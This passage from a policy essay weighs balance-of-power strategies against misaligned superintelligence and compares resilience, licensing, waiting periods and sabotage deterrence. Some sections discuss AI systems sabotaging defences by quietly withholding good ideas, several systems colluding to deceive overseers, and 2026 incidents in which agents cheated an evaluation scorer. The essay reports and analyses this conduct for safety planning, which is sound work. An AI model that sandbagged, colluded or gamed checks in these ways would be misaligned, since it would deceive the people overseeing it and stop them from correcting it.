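Wohlforth and colleagues attribute such failures partly to each state's wish to leave resistance to others. States also often couldn't tell which neighbour was the most dangerous, and rulers struggled to copy the reforms that had made a rival strong. Modern Europe has a better record, but its coalitions needed time and repeated attempts, which opponents of a superintelligence might not get. The first five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France lost or broke up, and only the sixth and seventh defeated Napoleon, in 1814 and 1815.

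The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect companies, governments and their AIs to unite in time against a hostile system. Barak's proposal doesn't depend on a late coalition, since he wants loyal systems to dominate from the start. The record also offers some hope, because humanity would begin as the dominant power, and misaligned AIs planning to overthrow it would be tempted to let the others take the risks or to change sides. Copies of one model are the worrying exception, since they may share goals more closely than any two states do.

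### Defences that never get built

A disloyal defender can do great harm without attacking anyone, by doing its job badly. Demski raised this objection to Buterin's proposed defences against an engineered disease. In AI 2027, AIs would produce all of these defences, and the best AIs are allied with one another. Demski argued that if one of the defences threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

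Davidson replied that people might notice. The company could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

An AI's failure to suggest a good idea is weaker evidence of sabotage if honest AIs often miss good ideas too. Suppose the staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is sabotaging their work. Suppose also that an honest AI would miss any particular good idea 30 per cent of the time, while a saboteur would always leave out the one that threatened it. If the staff find that this idea is missing, their suspicion should rise only to 27 per cent. Five such omissions would raise it to 98 per cent if they were independent, but a saboteur may need to leave out only one idea.

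Kokotajlo argued that the staff would never agree on what it meant if an AI neglected a defensive project. He compared them to the public, which doesn't want OpenAI to gather unaccountable power. Outside experts could list the ten best reforms to prevent this. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was carrying out none of them, yet few people would take that as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise work visibly on the defensive projects that didn't threaten it and neglect the ones that did.

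Finnveden thought the comparison understated the staff's power over their AI, which would be far greater than the power a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted it and where only a few junior employees were worried. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make the effort his test required.

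Davidson's test would be most useful if a company made it routine before anyone had reason for suspicion, because leaders who already trust an AI are unlikely to start it. The test also works only for ideas that human experts can think of, but some defences are easier to check than to invent. An engineer can measure what an air filter catches, whoever designed it. Security software is harder to verify because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake and stay hidden for years.

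### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can make it difficult for AI systems to collude. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he rejects the assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. He argues that a conspiracy to deceive people is fragile because a single system that refuses to join can expose it. He therefore recommends using many different systems with narrow tasks, limiting their memory and their communication with one another, and having some of them look for faults in the others' work.

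If each reviewer independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a bad plan, the plan would get past five reviewers 17 per cent of the time and past ten only 3 per cent. As with the hundred guards, this calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent. The results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that choosing models from different families makes them only partly independent. Giving them different information and incentives might make them more so.

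The incidents and experiments of 2026 offer some support for Drexler's other conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could communicate freely, ran for days and shared an interest in fooling the scorer. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents without that experience. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so limiting memory removed most of the effect.

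But OpenAI also believed that its agents were isolated, which shows how hard it is to enforce such limits on systems that are good at hacking. The limits also have practical drawbacks. A commenter on Barak's Windows on Theory post objected that Drexler's approach would slow everything down, because people would have to control enough of the decisions to keep the systems aligned. Agents that remember their work, share notes and run for days are more useful to customers, so a company that gave up these features would risk losing business to a competitor that kept them.

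Complete isolation would also stop honest agents from giving the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's networks. Developers could instead restrict what agents say to one another but give every agent an easy way to reach a person. Few of the Hugging Face agents thought about raising the alarm, and most of those decided that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Clear instructions and a reporting channel would easily have removed both reasons for staying quiet, though they would not help if all the systems were determined to do so.

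## Should governments build resilience or restrict AI?

Only governments can make rules for every developer or pay for defences that no company has a reason to build. A government that accepts the balance-of-power argument will mostly want to strengthen defenders. One that fears a decisive lead, or a weapon that nobody can defend against, will want to stop companies from building or releasing the most dangerous systems.

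### One chokepoint or many defences

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can control without drastic measures. It opposes *nonproliferation*, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight releases. These policies depend entirely on controlling the few companies able to train the best models. A leak, a theft or a cheaper training method would get around that control, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

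Training a model to a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $28 million in two years and less than $1 million in four. A licensing system that began with a handful of companies would eventually have to cover universities, small firms and criminals.

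Bernardi and colleagues point out that rules that apply only to the current leaders would remain more practical. Such rules might restrain the first company to build a superintelligence, but they wouldn't stop others from building one later.

Software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers and many others share the work of building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the free press, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems and shield whistleblowers, and they expect these measures to be useful however AI turns out. They also favour competition and open model releases, but concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

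They add that restriction would leave fewer models in use, so one flaw could expose every product built on the same model, much as flaws in Windows helped worms spread in the 2000s. But models from different developers already share many errors, so having more developers may give less protection than this comparison suggests.

Spreading defences widely works best where partial adoption still helps. A school that patches its computers is safer even if the hospital next door doesn't. The approach works badly against something like a mirror bacterium, where a single release is enough to cause the harm. The DNA screening and tracking of materials that Narayanan and Kapoor favour for biology also restrict people at a chokepoint, but that chokepoint is physical, so falling AI training costs don't remove it.

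### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI and agrees that AI's economic effects so far look ordinary, but he is much more worried about its dangers. He argues that earlier technologies also started contests between attack and defence that ended in a new equilibrium, but a car could not turn itself into a fighter jet or a virus, while AI may gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal and that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep products that are too dangerous off the market.

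Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It responds to harms that people anticipate, not harms that have occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as AI companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

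The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

This test suits misuse better than misalignment. If a company's own AI escapes and causes damage, the company is directly responsible, so restricting the company is a less extraordinary step. Waiting for proof of harm is also only reasonable if society can survive the first case, and people who fear a superintelligence deny that it can.

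Kapoor and Narayanan support their caution with cases in which the US government overreached. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the encryption controls, and online banking now depends on encryption. Nuclear weapons are the main case for restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that controls on them were partly enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI and consider export controls on chips a modest measure that gains a few months at most.

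They also ask supporters of restriction how far the restrictions should go. Thompson does not say whether he would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or restrict where researchers may work. Without a defined limit, the government's powers could grow with each new model.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience, which they favour, is hard to put into practice. It requires legislators to approve funding, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and they write that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restriction may need only a decision by the president. Governments have therefore invested too little in resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if this continues, governments will have to adopt restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

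### Buying time to adapt

A middle position is to use restrictions to give society time to build resilience. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to serious damage into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two stages. *Adaptation* means reducing the damage at the other three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

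They apply this to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid:

| Stage | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer attempts | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Fewer attempts succeed | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Less damage from a success | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

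Halving the damage at each of the three stages would reduce the total to an eighth, so no single measure has to be very effective. Remedies are easy to neglect because they have no effect until something goes wrong. Maersk recovered from NotPetya with the help of a server that a power cut happened to have taken offline, when an offline backup would have been more reliable.

The framework is less convincing when AI itself is the danger. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that if institutions hand too many decisions to AI, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, but that works only while people still have the power to remove them.

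In a 2025 post on her blog Rising Tide, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the name *adaptation buffer* to the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when almost anyone can get it. Toner doubts that governments can permanently prevent such abilities from spreading, and wants them to use the buffer to prepare. As with software flaws, the buffer has to be longer than the time needed to devise and install a defence.

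Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train, and the richest likely attacker can spend $10 million. If training costs fall sixfold a year, the attacker can afford to train such a model after about 2.6 years. But if another company releases an open-weight model with the same ability after six months, the buffer is only six months, and someone stealing the model could end it sooner. The buffer lasts only until the attacker can get the ability by the quickest route, so better security at AI companies may add more time than making training more expensive.

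### How much time is there?

President Trump tried to create a buffer with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, though people often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order covers models that pass a classified test of hacking ability, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous only because it was misaligned or good at biology.

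The same order also contains measures that Kapoor and Narayanan would call resilience. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But the order provides no new money and only asks officials to look for funds in existing grant programmes.

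The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its rules in October, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain them. Lawyers criticise the order for different reasons. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that its structure is sound but should have been mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids normal rulemaking, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's third sign of an extraordinary intervention.

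Congress has not yet passed a law on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, but most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, training a model with today's abilities would by then take about a fifteenth of the computing power it takes now.

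*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

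The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of such delays. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports most of the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
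|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all office work; 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | 3.5–5 months until AI can do nearly all office work |

The training delay achieves little because researchers keep working during it and can use what they learn in the postponed run. Waiting periods have more effect because they slow the research itself, although companies can continue it with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland warns that the effect of waiting periods is very uncertain and that the figure of two to three days is probably a little too low. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer slowdown, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate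 what short delays achieve. But the estimates depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development. If it does not, a delay matters less because defenders already have more time.

Four months would be enough time for a slow hospital to install a patch, but not for anyone to test and manufacture a vaccine or replace a government's encryption. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

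A company that delays alone also loses some of its lead, which makes a decisive advantage less likely but may put a less careful company in front. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone together. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who applied the strategy-stealing argument to AI, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If he is right, most of Kapoor and Narayanan's measures would come too late.

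### Armour or police

People who want to preserve a balance of power also disagree about what to strengthen. Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He wants inventors and governments to favour technologies, such as clean indoor air and secure software, that protect people without giving anyone power over others. In a passage Kokotajlo quotes in his LessWrong reply, Buterin says defence should rely more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on hunting down attackers. Bostrom's worldwide surveillance would be an extreme version of the second approach.

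Buterin's reason is that a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance and force and use it to attack. Such a system would also alarm other countries, which could not be sure its owner would use it only for defence. An air filter has neither problem. But protection can also alarm rivals, because a country that no longer feared retaliation would be freer to attack.

Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but argues that societies control murder by catching murderers, because nobody could give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the important thing is for the most powerful AIs to be aligned at every moment. Weaker misaligned systems might then be tolerable.

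The comparison with murder supports Kokotajlo less than it seems to. Police can catch murderers because the police are far stronger than any one murderer, but nobody could hunt down a misaligned AI that was already the strongest actor. Detectives also start work after somebody has died, which is too late if the first attack could kill most people. And if Eisner is right, murder declined in Europe mainly because fewer people wanted to kill, so neither armour nor detectives explain most of the decline. Kokotajlo's point about feasibility still holds, since no one could put armour around every forest and field.

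Kokotajlo wants international coordination, which he compares to the UN Security Council, rather than one dominant AI that does the policing. Noah Weinberger, a commenter who studies political science, objected that each of the council's five permanent members could veto a binding treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a balance that needs no treaty. They expect that if one state seemed close to a decisive advantage in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would either use the AI against them or lose control of it. Knowing this, no state would seek such an advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

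Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could attack power stations or bomb data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making this ladder of escalation clear to everyone and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This plan works only if the largest AI projects stay easy to damage, whereas Buterin wants to leave as few easy targets as possible.

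Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim retaliates afterwards. To stop a rival from using AI to gain dominance, a state has to act before the danger arrives, although nothing visible separates an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show that researchers inside have found a much better algorithm. A government could easily strike too early, or not notice until it was too late.

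A successful strike might also achieve little. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a country that lost half its AI chips could make up for the loss in under five months, provided its research continued at the same pace. It would then have a strong reason to hide its remaining chips underground. Repeated strikes would cause longer delays, but bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war that did far more damage than the AI had done by then.

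A threat can deter without being certain. Nuclear powers have never known exactly what would provoke one another, and this has often made them careful. But a government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept a large risk of losing a data centre to sabotage. The threat of sabotage also deters only those with something to lose. It would not stop an AI that had already escaped or a terrorist with an open-weight model, so Hendrycks and his co-authors combine it with controls on chips and model weights.

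### The cost of being wrong

Each policy depends on beliefs about AI that may turn out to be false.

| Policy | What it assumes | Cost if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience, including open models | People can keep control of AI with ordinary measures | Nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded |
| Licences and bans | Superintelligence is near, and few can build it | Less competition, lost benefits and lasting government power over research |
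| Short delays | Defenders will use the extra time | Careful companies fall behind and nothing else changes |
| Threats of sabotage | Rivals can recognise a bid for dominance and stop it | A war over an ordinary data centre, or no warning at all |

Comparing expected losses seems a natural way to choose. Suppose restriction causes a loss of 1 unit and an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause a loss of 50. If restriction always prevented the disaster, it would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 2 per cent. If it worked only one time in ten, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about restriction because they differ over whether it works.

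In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. They argue that there is no record of similar events on which to base the probabilities, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that a compromise would work, since open models reduce the danger of concentrated power but increase the danger of a runaway superintelligence. They prefer policies that do good, or at least no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Better patching, DNA screening, backup power and independent audits all meet that standard.

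Open release of the most capable models does not pass it so easily. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open release cautiously for now and be ready to change course. The United States could change course on encryption by lifting export controls, but officials can't take back a published model. Its developer can't control it either, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Even a government that expects AI to remain normal therefore has a good reason to test the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights. The US government might struggle to act on the results, because recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.
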